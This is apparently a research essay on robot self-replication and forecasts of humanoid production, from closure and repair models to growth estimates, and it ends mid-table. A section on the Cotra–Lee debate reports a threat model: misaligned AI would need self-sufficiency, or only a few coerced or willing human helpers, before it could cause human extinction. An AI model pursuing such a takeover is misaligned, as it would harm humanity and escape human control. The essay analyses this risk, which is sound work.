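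Other sensors can partly make up for a lack of touch sensing. Xiao and colleagues estimated contact from the turning force in the gripper's motor, and found this crucial for noticing when an object slipped and for controlling the grip. Their result partly supports Brooks, since cameras alone were not enough, but the extra information came from a motor the robot already had. Factories can also put sensors in tools, such as an electric screwdriver that measures turning force and can detect a crossed thread even if the robot's fingers feel nothing.

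Recordings of people may capture some of the benefits of touch even if they don't record touch itself. Someone using a handheld gripper feels a part catch and shifts it slightly, and the recording includes the shift. A robot can learn the movement, but it may not be able to tell when to use it if the camera images look the same whether or not the part has caught.

Judging by the results so far, much of Brooks's objection still holds for the hardest assembly work. Liyiming Ke, a Physical Intelligence researcher who worked on the screw experiment, still names fine manipulation as one of the biggest technical obstacles, along with active perception (moving to get a better view), according to China Research Collective's *Member’s Commentary*. Touch matters most in tasks where neither a camera nor a tool can help, such as guiding a cable through a closed limb or feeling whether two gears mesh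 smoothly. A direct test of its value would be to train the same robot on the same assembly task with and without touch data.

### Whether factory data helps elsewhere

Experiments show that robots can transfer skills to new settings. Generalist had different people collect its general and task-specific data in different places, and the general data still helped. Its GEN-1 model had to learn both a new task and a new robot body from about an hour of data.

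But these models went from varied experience to one narrow task, while data from a robot factory would have to prepare robots for varied tasks from narrow experience. Thousands of hours of fitting joints and plugging in cables probably teach a robot little about folding laundry or caring for a patient. Even within the factory, a robot that always receives parts in the same position may not learn what to do when they arrive in a heap.

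The data should be more useful in other factories, including those that supply the robot maker. Fitting a bearing into a gearbox is much like fitting a pin into a hole, and loading a testing machine is much like loading a machine tool. Transferring these skills would help the production loop more than a general improvement in household skills, because robots could take over more of the work of making their own components. It would help less with tasks such as correcting a grinding process, where the hard part is diagnosing the fault.

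A robot maker could make its training data more useful by moving robots between jobs, changing how parts arrive and recording work at its suppliers. Each change would reduce output somewhat at first, since robots are slowest when a job is new to them. A company short of robots to sell would be tempted to keep each one on the job it has already learned.

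## How much of the supply chain robots would have to cover

Better training could let robots take over more of the work needed to produce each new robot. How long the resulting growth can last depends on what they still can't supply. A production system's closure is the share of the parts, materials and work it needs that it can provide itself. A robot industry with 95 percent closure has to buy the other 5 percent, and in the long run it can grow no faster than the supply of what it buys.

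### Why 95 percent is very different from 100 percent

Suppose every robot needs a fixed set of chips, and robots can make everything else. Chip makers can supply enough for 1 million robots this year, and they raise that supply by 30 percent a year. The robot industry makes 100,000 robots this year and quadruples its output every year, as humanoid makers have recently done. It uses up the whole chip supply after t years, where

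100,000 · 4^t = 1,000,000 · 1.3^t

After about two years, the industry is making 1.7 million robots a year. From then on, production can grow only 30 percent a year, so it doubles every 2.6 years instead of every six months.

Starting with ten times as many chips would delay the limit by two years, and halving the chips in each robot would delay it by seven months. In both cases, growth would still slow to 30 percent a year afterwards. If designers instead cut the chips per robot by 20 percent every year, production could keep growing by just over 60 percent a year.

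Raising closure from 95 to 99 percent has a similar effect to starting with more chips. It cuts purchases per robot to a fifth, so the same outside supply is enough for five times as many robots. At the industry's original pace, fast growth lasts about 17 months longer, but only full closure removes the limit.

A real limit would be less rigid, because a shortage would raise chip prices and chip makers would invest more. Robots might also help build and run chip factories, but chip making would then be part of the production loop.

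### Von Neumann's machine and its spare parts

The idea of closure comes from the theory of self-reproducing machines, which John von Neumann began to develop in the late 1940s. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early research, describes his design, in which a building unit reads coded instructions from a tape and makes whatever machine they describe. A copying unit duplicates the tape, and a control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes the whole machine, the machine builds a second one with its own copy of the tape.

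Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a building unit that follows the instructions on a tape and a copying unit that duplicates the same tape without interpreting it. This avoids the endless regress sceptics had predicted, in which the machine would need a full description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on.

In one version of von Neumann's self-copying machine, the machine moves around in a "sea" of spare parts made by someone else, picks them up one at a time and throws back those it doesn't need. Von Neumann knew that the choice of parts determines how hard the problem is, and wanted parts "neither too large nor too small". If a robot only had to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot, copying itself would be trivial. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1963), the text of a 1948 lecture, sets aside how the elementary parts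 work and concentrates on how to combine them.

Von Neumann also left the question of how the machine would get energy for later, and he gave it no way to repair itself. He died in 1957 without finishing the design. The only version he worked out in detail was a pattern on a grid of about 200,000 cells, which nobody ran on a computer until the 1990s.

### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980, a ten-week NASA summer study considered where the parts would come from. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the resulting design for a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. It would start as a "seed" of 100 tons, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and expand over the first year into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would pave the ground with melted rock and carry soil to a chemical plant. Other machines would cast, cut and assemble parts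 and extend a roof of solar cells. The factory would then make 100 tons of machinery a year, enough for one copy of the seed.

The team assumed this one-year replication time instead of deriving it from the design, and its growth figures are very sensitive to such assumptions. If each factory builds its own copy, the number of factories doubles every year, and after 18 years they make 13 million tons a year. If all the factories work together on one copy at a time, each new one starts helping sooner, and the number grows 2.7-fold every year. After 18 years they then make 3.7 billion tons a year, close to the team's estimate of the world's industrial output. Neither calculation allows for factories wearing out.

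Earlier studies had concluded that space factories could achieve 90 to 96 percent closure. One design published by the National Space Society would build solar power satellites from about 90 percent lunar material, importing only what the Moon lacks or is too hard to make in space. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that people need but can't make themselves. Typical examples are microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

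The NASA team was more ambitious. As Freitas and Merkle point out, it aimed to make every material and part on the Moon, and the seed included a 7-ton chip plant. People or computers on Earth might still supervise the work.

The last few percent of the materials were by far the hardest to obtain. For each chemical element n, the team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make a kilogram of machinery:

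Rₙ = Oₙ/(Eₙ·Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the machinery, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of the element that the chemical plant extracts, which the team set at 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil, so each kilogram of a machine that is half iron takes only about 4 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million, so each kilogram of a machine that is 1 percent copper takes about 750 kilograms of soil.

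A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of its own mass. The team reduced this to 45 kilograms by using only 18 elements, with wiring made of aluminium and insulated with spun basalt, for example. With either mix, 90 percent closure took no more than 14 kilograms. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the same analysis at a conference, suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and import the rest.

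Parts raise a similar problem, because a machine that makes a missing part has its own parts, which may require still more machines. If each part on the list adds r new ones on average, the complete list is 1/(1 − r) times as long as the original. It is twice as long at r = 0.5, ten times as long at r = 0.9 and endless at r = 1. We know the list can end because the world's industry, including its workers, makes all its own machines. But Freitas and Gilbreath note that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

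### Later designs and laboratory machines

In their 2004 survey, Freitas and Merkle describe a car factory that came close to making all its own parts. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, received iron ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations and turned them into steel, tyres, engines and finished cars. But it did not have to make chips, and its cars could not help run the factory as robots could.

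Another of Freitas and Merkle's examples is a $3.2 million plant designed for developing countries. It could make more than 700 kinds of small factory, each in a shipping container, for products from nails to ball bearings. Freitas and Merkle think these small factories might together be able to make another such plant, but found no evidence either way. People would operate all the machines, so even a plant that could copy itself would not reduce the need for labour.

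Laboratory machines have reproduced themselves only in a much narrower sense. In the 1950s, experimenters made simple mechanical parts that assembled themselves into copies of an existing arrangement. By 2004, others had built LEGO robots that could copy themselves without human control, according to Freitas and Merkle. All of these machines started from ready-made parts, so they reached only the first of the NASA team's nine milestones. Later milestones require a machine to start from feedstock such as metal bars, and then from raw materials.

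*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes reaching full closure gradually. A company would land 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years, and people would operate it remotely at first. Each generation of machines would make a larger share of the next, until the industry needed nothing from Earth. By then it would have anywhere from 60 to 100,000 humanoids, depending on how fast it grew.

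| System | What it does itself | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's machine | Assembly and copying of instructions | Finished parts, energy |
| Earlier space factories | 90 to 96 percent of materials | Chips, bearings, instruments |
| NASA's lunar factory (goal) | All materials, parts and energy | The seed, perhaps supervision |
| LEGO robots | Assembly | Prepared modules |
| *Bootstrapping Space Industry* | A growing share, eventually everything | 12 tons of equipment, remote operators at first |

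In 1995, Raj Reddy, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the goals AI could reach within twenty years, but more than thirty years later, no robot maker is close to building one.

### What is hardest to cover today

Space engineers measured closure by weight because they had to pay to launch every kilogram. Weight is a poor measure for a robot industry on Earth, which could make 99.9 percent of each robot by weight and still have to stop because it had no chips.

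Chips are also among the hardest parts for an automated supply chain to make. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine can weigh 35,000 times as much as its product. Building that machine takes many other specialised machines, which greatly lengthens the list of parts robots would have to make. Many sensors contain chips too.

Magnets depend on mines and refineries that robot makers don't control. A robot industry could design around some scarce materials, as the NASA team did, but it would probably have to accept heavier or weaker motors. Ores are also scattered around the world, so full closure would require capable robots at many remote sites.

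The lunar factory's nominal power was 1.7 megawatts for 100 tons of machinery a year. At that rate, making a million 60-kilogram humanoids a year, including the mining and refining, would take roughly a gigawatt of continuous power, or the output of a large nuclear reactor. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, since the team's estimates ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts and ores on Earth differ from lunar soil.

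The world's power grids could easily spare one gigawatt. But if production doubled every six months, within two years the industry would need ten gigawatts, and connecting one large plant to the grid can take years.

### Maintenance and working life

Robots also have to maintain themselves and their factories. In the labour equation, a shorter working life raises d, the share of the stock that wears out each year. The table shows how long the robot stock would take to double without human labour, using the same round numbers as before (1,000 hours of labour to make a robot, which then does 2,500 human hours of work a year).

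| Average working life | f = 0.1 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.6 years | 7 months |
| 5 years | 14 years | 8 months |
| 2 years | stock shrinks | 11 months |
| 1 year | stock shrinks | 2.8 years |
| 9 months | stock shrinks | stock shrinks |

If half of the robots make more robots, extending their lifespan from five years to ten has little effect on how quickly the stock doubles, but shortening it from two years to one triples the doubling time. If only a tenth make robots, the stock grows only if robots last more than four years.

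Repairs can extend a robot's life, but they also take labour. If each robot in the stock needs r human hours of repair a year, the growth rate falls to

g = (f·e·u − r)/h − d

Suppose robots last five years and need about five hours of repair a week, or 250 hours a year. At f = 0.1, repairs would take up all the labour that the robot industry gets from its robots, leaving none for making new ones. At f = 0.5, repairs would lengthen the doubling time from 8 months to about 10.

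Five hours a week is plausible because humanoids have many parts that can fail. If an average actuator lasts five years and failures occur at random, a robot with 28 actuators would have one fail about every two months. Adding hands with another 50 actuators would mean a failure roughly every three weeks. Simpler hands would therefore reduce repair work as well as the number of scarce gears needed.

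Once chips limit production, the robot stock eventually grows as fast as the chip supply, however long robots last. But if chip supply grows 30 percent a year, 43 percent of new robots replace old ones when robots last five years, compared with 66 percent when they last two. The same chips would therefore support a stock about 65 percent larger if robots lasted five years. Reusing chips from worn-out robots would reduce the difference.

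### How soon could AI do without people?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when full closure will arrive. Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. They would have to run the power plants, mines and chip factories, and build and repair the robots that work there. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

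Cotra cares about this because it bears on the risk of an AI takeover. AI systems with goals at odds with humanity's would destroy themselves if they drove people extinct while they still needed human labour. They would therefore seem to need to be self-sufficient before they could deliberately cause complete human extinction.

Like Rodney Brooks, Lee argues that today's humanoids can't handle objects nearly as well as people can, partly because their hands have so little sense of touch. Cotra thinks the robots' software is the larger problem. If so, better AI could quickly make the tens of thousands of existing humanoids much more useful. Clara Collier, the moderator, adds that other sensors might make up for a poor sense of touch, much as laser and radar sensors help self-driving cars.

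Tesla's trouble with Optimus hands supports Lee's view, while robots that plug in cables with simple grippers support Cotra's. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. Robot makers are well placed to do this because they control the design of their products and factories.

Lee says a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth using. Cotra asks whether a steady doubling of production is enough to project when there will be sufficient robots, as people do with solar panels and batteries. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably as production grows, but doubts that reliability can be forecast the same way. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly, but it was very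 hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 percent would take.

Cotra's other reply is that highly intelligent AI might bypass conventional robots by inventing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades. Lee's argument about repair is strong for today's robots, though robots would not have to last as long as people. If half of them were making more robots and repairs were quick, a two-year lifespan would be enough for fast growth.

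**Tacit knowledge.** Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, restarting the factories could take decades. Thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could rediscover much of it by experiment.

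Lee questions how large the profit would be, since chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from building more factories, as AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Her argument is stronger for chip factories than for the thousands of less profitable processes that supply them. It also matters whether people are still there while the AI learns. Lee's thought experiment removes them all at once, but Cotra forecasts that AI would learn from them for years.

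Some work is hard to automate because it is scattered in small amounts across many places. Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles, connecting cables in crawl spaces and doing the last 1 percent of the work at a mine in Chile. Suppose robots do 99 percent of the work at a mine with 100 employees. The remaining work would occupy only one person, but if someone must always be on site, the mine needs about four people on 40-hour weeks. Its workforce therefore falls 25-fold instead of 100-fold.

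Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such tasks together, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from one broad body of training. Lee expects companies to keep choosing specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job, with a person doing the rest, because that is cheaper than using a humanoid. Even if Lee is right, automating 99 percent of the work could let the same number of people support up to 100 times the output, as long as they could be where the work was.

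Cotra also proposes a weaker milestone, based on how many people AI systems still need. She guesses that they need tens of millions today, and wants researchers to track the number by mapping what people and machines do at each stage of AI production. At some point, AI might need only a few thousand people, wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions. Lee agrees that AI might be able to direct a society in this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people.

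The number of people needed matters for takeover risk because a system that depends on tens of millions of people needs the cooperation of a large part of society. If it needed only hundreds or thousands, it might manage with people it had coerced or who willingly sided with it.

Cotra and Lee would both change their forecasts based on evidence from the next two to three years. Cotra would expect self-sufficiency later if general-purpose robotics stagnated or automation stopped spreading through the supply chain. Lee would expect it sooner if humanoids quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair. Rapid progress in other kinds of robot would not persuade him, since those robots might still need people working beside them.

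## Published estimates of how much faster production could become

Some forecasts of robot production assume that people do all the work of expanding it, and others assume that robots do. None models in detail the years in between, when people and robots would share the work. Comparing the two kinds of forecast is the clearest way to see what robots building robots might add.

### Expansion by human workers

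Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, causing a demand shock, and estimate how far human engineers and workers could raise production over the next three years. They judge a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck, particularly with the supply of reducers.

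Part of their evidence comes from wars, which have suddenly raised demand for complicated products. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after each shock, so 1.25 means growth of 25 percent a year.

| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
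| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones (flown by video link), Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes rubber, an industry that the United States built from almost nothing in four years, and drones, which makers at first assembled in small workshops. The choice of cases matters because the effect compounds. Over three years, a factor of 1.4 raises output to 2.7 times the trend, and a factor of 2.2 raises it to almost 11 times. Over the same period, the factor for drones would raise output only about 70 percent above the trend, and the factor for rubber would raise it to 100 times the trend.

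For humanoids, they assume that before the shock, growth slows to a doubling every nine months and production reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Continuing at that pace would give 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. Applying the wartime factors gives 9 to 34 million, which they round to 10 to 30 million. Their final estimate is lower because building new factories and reducer lines would take most of 2028, leaving about two years of fast growth. The "clearly achievable" range is very cautious because the assumed trend would slightly exceed it even without a shock.

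The starting point looks realistic so far. Humanoid makers shipped robots at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, and doubling every nine months would bring that rate to roughly 230,000 a year by the end of 2027.

Robots could do a large share of the industry's work during such an expansion, if they were capable enough. To reach 5 to 10 million robots a year, output has to double about every seven months. At that pace, the stock of robots equals about ten months of current output. Using the earlier round numbers (1,000 hours of labour to build each robot, and 2,500 human hours of work from each robot a year), a tenth of the stock could supply about a fifth of the labour needed, and half could supply all of it. These shares stay the same as the industry grows, because the stock and yearly output grow at the same rate.

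Finding human workers, by contrast, gets harder as production grows. If each robot takes 1,000 hours of labour, making 200,000 robots a year requires 100,000 people, making 10 million requires 5 million people, and making 100 million requires 50 million. Robot labour would therefore matter most at production rates above those that Denain and Rivière forecast for 2030. Before then, it would mainly help by covering night shifts and easing local labour shortages.

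### Converting the car industry

*How quickly could robots scale up?*, a January 2025 essay by Todd, gives a much larger estimate of about a billion robots a year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If half of that capacity could be converted to make 80-kilogram robots, it would produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. Todd suggests that car makers might reach that output in under five years, comparing the change to their switch to planes and tanks during the Second World War.

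Todd expects buyers for that many because robots would become very cheap. The argument uses a learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage r each time production doubles:

C = C₀·(1 − r)^(log₂ n)

Here C₀ is the starting cost and n is the factor by which production has grown. A learning curve normally counts cumulative production, but when growth is steady, cumulative and yearly production grow at the same rate. Todd starts from $100,000 per robot at 10,000 robots a year and sets r at 20 percent, the rate for solar panels. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which cuts the cost to about $10,700, roughly what it costs to make a car. Since a humanoid contains a tenth of the material in a car, Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall to $1,000 or $2,000.

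A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Todd adds a similar amount for maintenance and 3 cents for electricity. Running the AI software might add $10 an hour at first, but if algorithms kept getting three times as efficient every year, that cost would become negligible within six years and the total would fall below $1 an hour.

The result depends heavily on r, which Todd says ranges from 5 to 40 percent across industries. After the same thousandfold increase, a robot would cost about $60,000 at 5 percent and $600 at 40 percent. Recent prices suggest a rate well below 20 percent. IDC's average humanoid price fell by about 19 percent in a year while shipments rose more than fivefold, or 8 percent per doubling. The price fell partly because of a shift to smaller models.

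However, the average price is already just under $30,000, far below Todd's starting point. If output grew another 200-fold, to about 10 million a year, the price would fall to around $5,500 at a learning rate of 20 percent or $16,000 at 8 percent. Even the higher price is less than half a year's pay for an American manual worker, so buyers would pay either price for a capable robot.

Todd's estimate of a billion robots is weaker, because a machine's weight is a poor guide to how hard it is to make. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid plants and car plants produce about the same number of machines per square foot. On that basis, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, about a tenth of Todd's figure. A billion humanoids would also need about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes, and Denain and Rivière expect production of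 these parts to grow at most 30-fold within three years of a demand shock.

Todd acknowledges that a component could hold back production and that growth would take much longer without the car plants. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. From the present rate of 64,000 a year, it would take 14 years, or seven if humanoid production kept doubling every six months.

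Todd says the argument adds little to what the researcher Carl Shulman has been saying for years, so their views shouldn't count as two independent estimates.

### Faster growth under superintelligent AI

In an exchange with Todd, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, offered a faster estimate. He guesses that output could grow about tenfold a year and reach a billion within five years if people expanded production with the urgency of a world war. Todd agreed with the broad picture but doubted that wartime industries had grown that fast for that long. Denain and Rivière's cases support his doubt. Going from 10,000 to a billion would take 11 years at the growth rate of American fighter plane production, and seven and a half even at the rate of synthetic rubber production.

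Todd and Kokotajlo both expect much faster growth if superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, directs the work. Todd guesses it could expand production 2 to 10 times as fast as has been possible historically. Kokotajlo thinks output could reach a billion robots a year within about one year of superintelligence arriving. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary of the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and most of the economy is automated by about 2029.

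Kokotajlo mainly argues that a superintelligent AI would need far less trial and error. It could study two decades of records from car and robot companies and, within a week, plan how to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year. Carrying out the plan might take six months. Some companies already work several times as fast as their competitors under the same physical constraints, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to exceed the best of them by at least as much.

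This argument is strongest for the debugging that takes up much of a factory's first year, as at Tesla's Fremont plant. It's much weaker for the machines that cut gears and screws. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in 12 months means doubling output every 22 days, while a precision grinder takes 12 to 24 months to arrive. Superintelligent AI would have to find a design that avoids precision-ground parts, get far more output from existing machines, or have grinders built much faster. Kokotajlo's estimate assumes that at least one of these would work, and the wartime cases provide no evidence on whether any would.

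### How fast robots could double themselves

Forethought's May 2025 note starts at a later stage, after robots have replaced human physical labour. Before that stage, Forethought expects AI to raise output by monitoring human workers through wearable sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and advising them in real time. Better guidance might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and office workers moving to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output 12-fold, which Forethought rounds to 10. Such a gain could greatly speed up robot production before robots did much of the work.

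For the robots that follow, Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. One divides the value of the machines and buildings in American manufacturing by the value the sector adds each year. In 2022 these figures were $5.4 trillion and $2.6 trillion (the note prints both as billions), which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. If every new machine were immediately used to make more machines, compounding would shorten this to 1.4 years, though replacing a tenth of the capital each year would lengthen it to about 1.8.

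Forethought then makes several rough adjustments. The calculation ignores human labour, which accounts for about half of production costs, but automated factories could run day and night. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The adjusted doubling time is roughly a year or less.

The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

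Forethought lengthens this estimate to one to two years, because building new factories in a hurry costs much more than using existing ones. It then halves the result, assuming AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay makes up much of a robot's cost. The earlier build-delay formula gives a similar answer. If robots earn back 2.4 times their cost each year and new capacity takes 12 months to build, the stock of robots doubles about every nine months.

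However, the note is inconsistent about the initial doubling time, which is on the order of a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix with the calculations. If growth later accelerates, this difference has a large effect on when all later developments happen.

### Would growth accelerate?

Under Forethought's rule, halving the effort to build a robot doubles the growth rate of the robot stock, so each doubling of the stock will be quicker than the last as long as experience keeps making robots easier to build. From studies of other industries, Forethought estimates that the stock would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Three doublings would match the figure for the American economy as a whole. The figure for computer chips was only a fifth of a doubling, which Forethought treats as an outlier.

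If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, each doubling takes about 79 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 4.8 years if the first took one year, or about 14.5 years if the first took three. An infinite number of robots is impossible, so the pattern must break at some point.

Forethought looks for that point in two ways. Fruit flies, which have brains and can respond to their surroundings, can double their numbers within days, and rats take about six weeks. Forethought therefore treats days or weeks as a rough limit on how fast self-reproducing machines could multiply. It also estimates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as people had made at the time of writing.

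If robots keep getting easier to make over that whole range, the doubling time falls from a year to a few days in Forethought's slowest case, a few hours in its middle case and less than a second in its fastest. No factory could assemble a robot in under a second, so the learning curve cannot hold over such a large increase.

Build delays would interrupt the acceleration much earlier. Suppose robots become 1,000 times as easy to make, as in Forethought's middle case, but new capacity still takes six months to build. By the build-delay formula, starting at a = 1, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 27 days, still far from a few hours. To double every week, the industry would also have to cut the delay to about five weeks. Energy would be another obstacle, since present solar panels take about a year to return the energy used to make them.

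Forethought warns that one kind of machine with a slower learning curve could delay all the others. Its claim that growth would accelerate for a while is therefore much better supported than its claim about doublings within days, which would require factories and power sources unlike any that exist now.

Kokotajlo agrees with much of Forethought's picture but thinks its timeline may be two to four times slower than AI 2027's. One reason for the difference is that a superintelligent AI might learn more from each robot it builds and so lower costs faster. The counterargument is that learning ten times as much per robot gives a single large gain, after which costs fall at the usual rate. Which is right depends on why learning slows. If people run out of ideas they can find, a smarter system could keep improving production for longer, but if each further improvement takes more physical testing,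 intelligence would help less.

### A model of the whole supply chain

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) replaces these rough ratios with data on the whole American economy. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. The underlying calculation, which appears in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 2017 government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from every other, along with data on their machines and buildings.

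The model is a modern version of von Neumann's. Each industry's output must cover what other industries use up, what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and what they need to expand:

x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of output, A gives the materials and services used up, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and K the machines and buildings needed. The model finds the highest rate g at which all industries can grow together. Binder then adds one complication at a time, holding technology at its 2017 level except for the automation of labour. The doubling times are for total physical output.

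| Assumption added | Factories staffed around the clock | Factories that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

A humanoid that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, yet the economy in this model takes around a year to double because robots are a tiny part of what it has to reproduce. Robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with 20 percent for construction and 17 percent for machinery. Forethought's payback calculation is therefore a poor guide to how fast a complete robot industry could grow.

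The tables in the series show that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers would cut the growth rate by about 40 percent, although Binder's article says that even an increase this large would have no significant effect. Switching from fossil fuels to solar power and batteries would slow growth by a similar amount.

These doubling times apply only to an economy already organised for growth. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the present American economy, which makes many consumer goods but relatively few machine tools. It assumes that robots and AI can do all the work from the first day and that living standards do not fall. Under the most plausible assumptions, energy output, which the series uses to measure the economy's size, takes about four to five years to double. With half of output reinvested and a six-month delay, the next doubling takes 2.3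 years.

In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and, with factories running around the clock, reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Robot labour gives no clear advantage over the first four years, because human workers could produce similar numbers. If production continued for a fourth year at the pace needed for Denain and Rivière's 5 to 10 million a year, the world would have roughly 13 to 28 million humanoids by then. Robot labour matters much more in the following four years, when human workers would probably become too scarce to keep up the same growth.

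The comparison is rough because the model limits robot production to what the economy can use, and its robot counts leave out construction delays. The model also assumes that AI can already do everything, whereas Denain and Rivière assume only that robots are capable and buyers are eager.

Binder's results are also relevant to Todd's idea of converting factories. Allowing the economy to dismantle existing buildings and machines and reuse their parts brings the first doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. This is because most of this capital either makes things people need or is housing, which is of little use for building factories. The result suggests that switching from cars to robots would do little to speed up the growth of everything else the robots depend on, though the switch itself could still be quick.

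The model's greatest weakness is its lack of detail. Even with 398 industries, it cannot separate thread grinders from other machinery. Robots barely appear in the 2017 tables, so Binder combines data from the makers of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment. Such data would not show a shortage of precision gears. The model also assumes full closure from the start, although Binder points out that production could still grow 20-fold if people had to do one task in 20.

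However, the 2017 methods were designed for expensive human labour. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster growth could be with existing or past methods. Automated companies would need no offices, for example, and could use cheap machines that wear out quickly. They might also return to the methods of 1947, which used more workers and less equipment for each tonne of steel. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Binder is fairly confident about the offices but much less so about the other changes.

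The same part casts doubt on Forethought's tenfold gain from AI-directed human labour. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms 90 percent of its competitors produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the differences between plants come from problems AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. That leaves far less room for improvement than Forethought's factor of three, unless AI can run factories much better than the best human managers.

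Forethought and Binder both estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, but their estimates are not independent. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of capital and value added, and Binder's series builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt.

### Ten to twenty years from a working prototype

In the debate with Cotra, Lee gives the most cautious estimate of how fast production could grow. Lee thinks that once someone has built a robot with all the physical abilities of a person, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are affordable and easy to repair.

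Lee bases this on machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, Lee saw delivery robots from the company Starship carrying lunches around a university campus. They were simple and already seemed reliable, and Lee expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects that low profit margins, repairs and the cost of human support staff held them back. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but the company still needs years to build enough cars and get regulators' approval.

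Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million in 10 to 20 years means doubling the robot stock every 9 to 18 months, and reaching a billion in that time means doubling it every 7 to 14 months. These rates overlap with those of Denain and Rivière and of Binder. Lee disagrees with faster forecasts mainly about when a good enough prototype will exist. If Cotra is right that software is the main obstacle, the expansion could begin with existing humanoids.

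### Where the estimates really disagree

The estimates count different things and start from different events:

| Estimate | What it counts | Who does the work | Starting point | Limiting input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Humanoids made per year | People | Demand shock at the end of 2027 | Reducers, new factories | 5 to 10 million after three years |
| Todd | Robots made per year | Mainly people | Robots that can do human jobs | Car-plant capacity, by weight | 1 billion within five years |
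| Kokotajlo | Humanoids made per year | People and machines directed by AI | Superintelligence | Speed of refitting factories | 1 billion after about one year |
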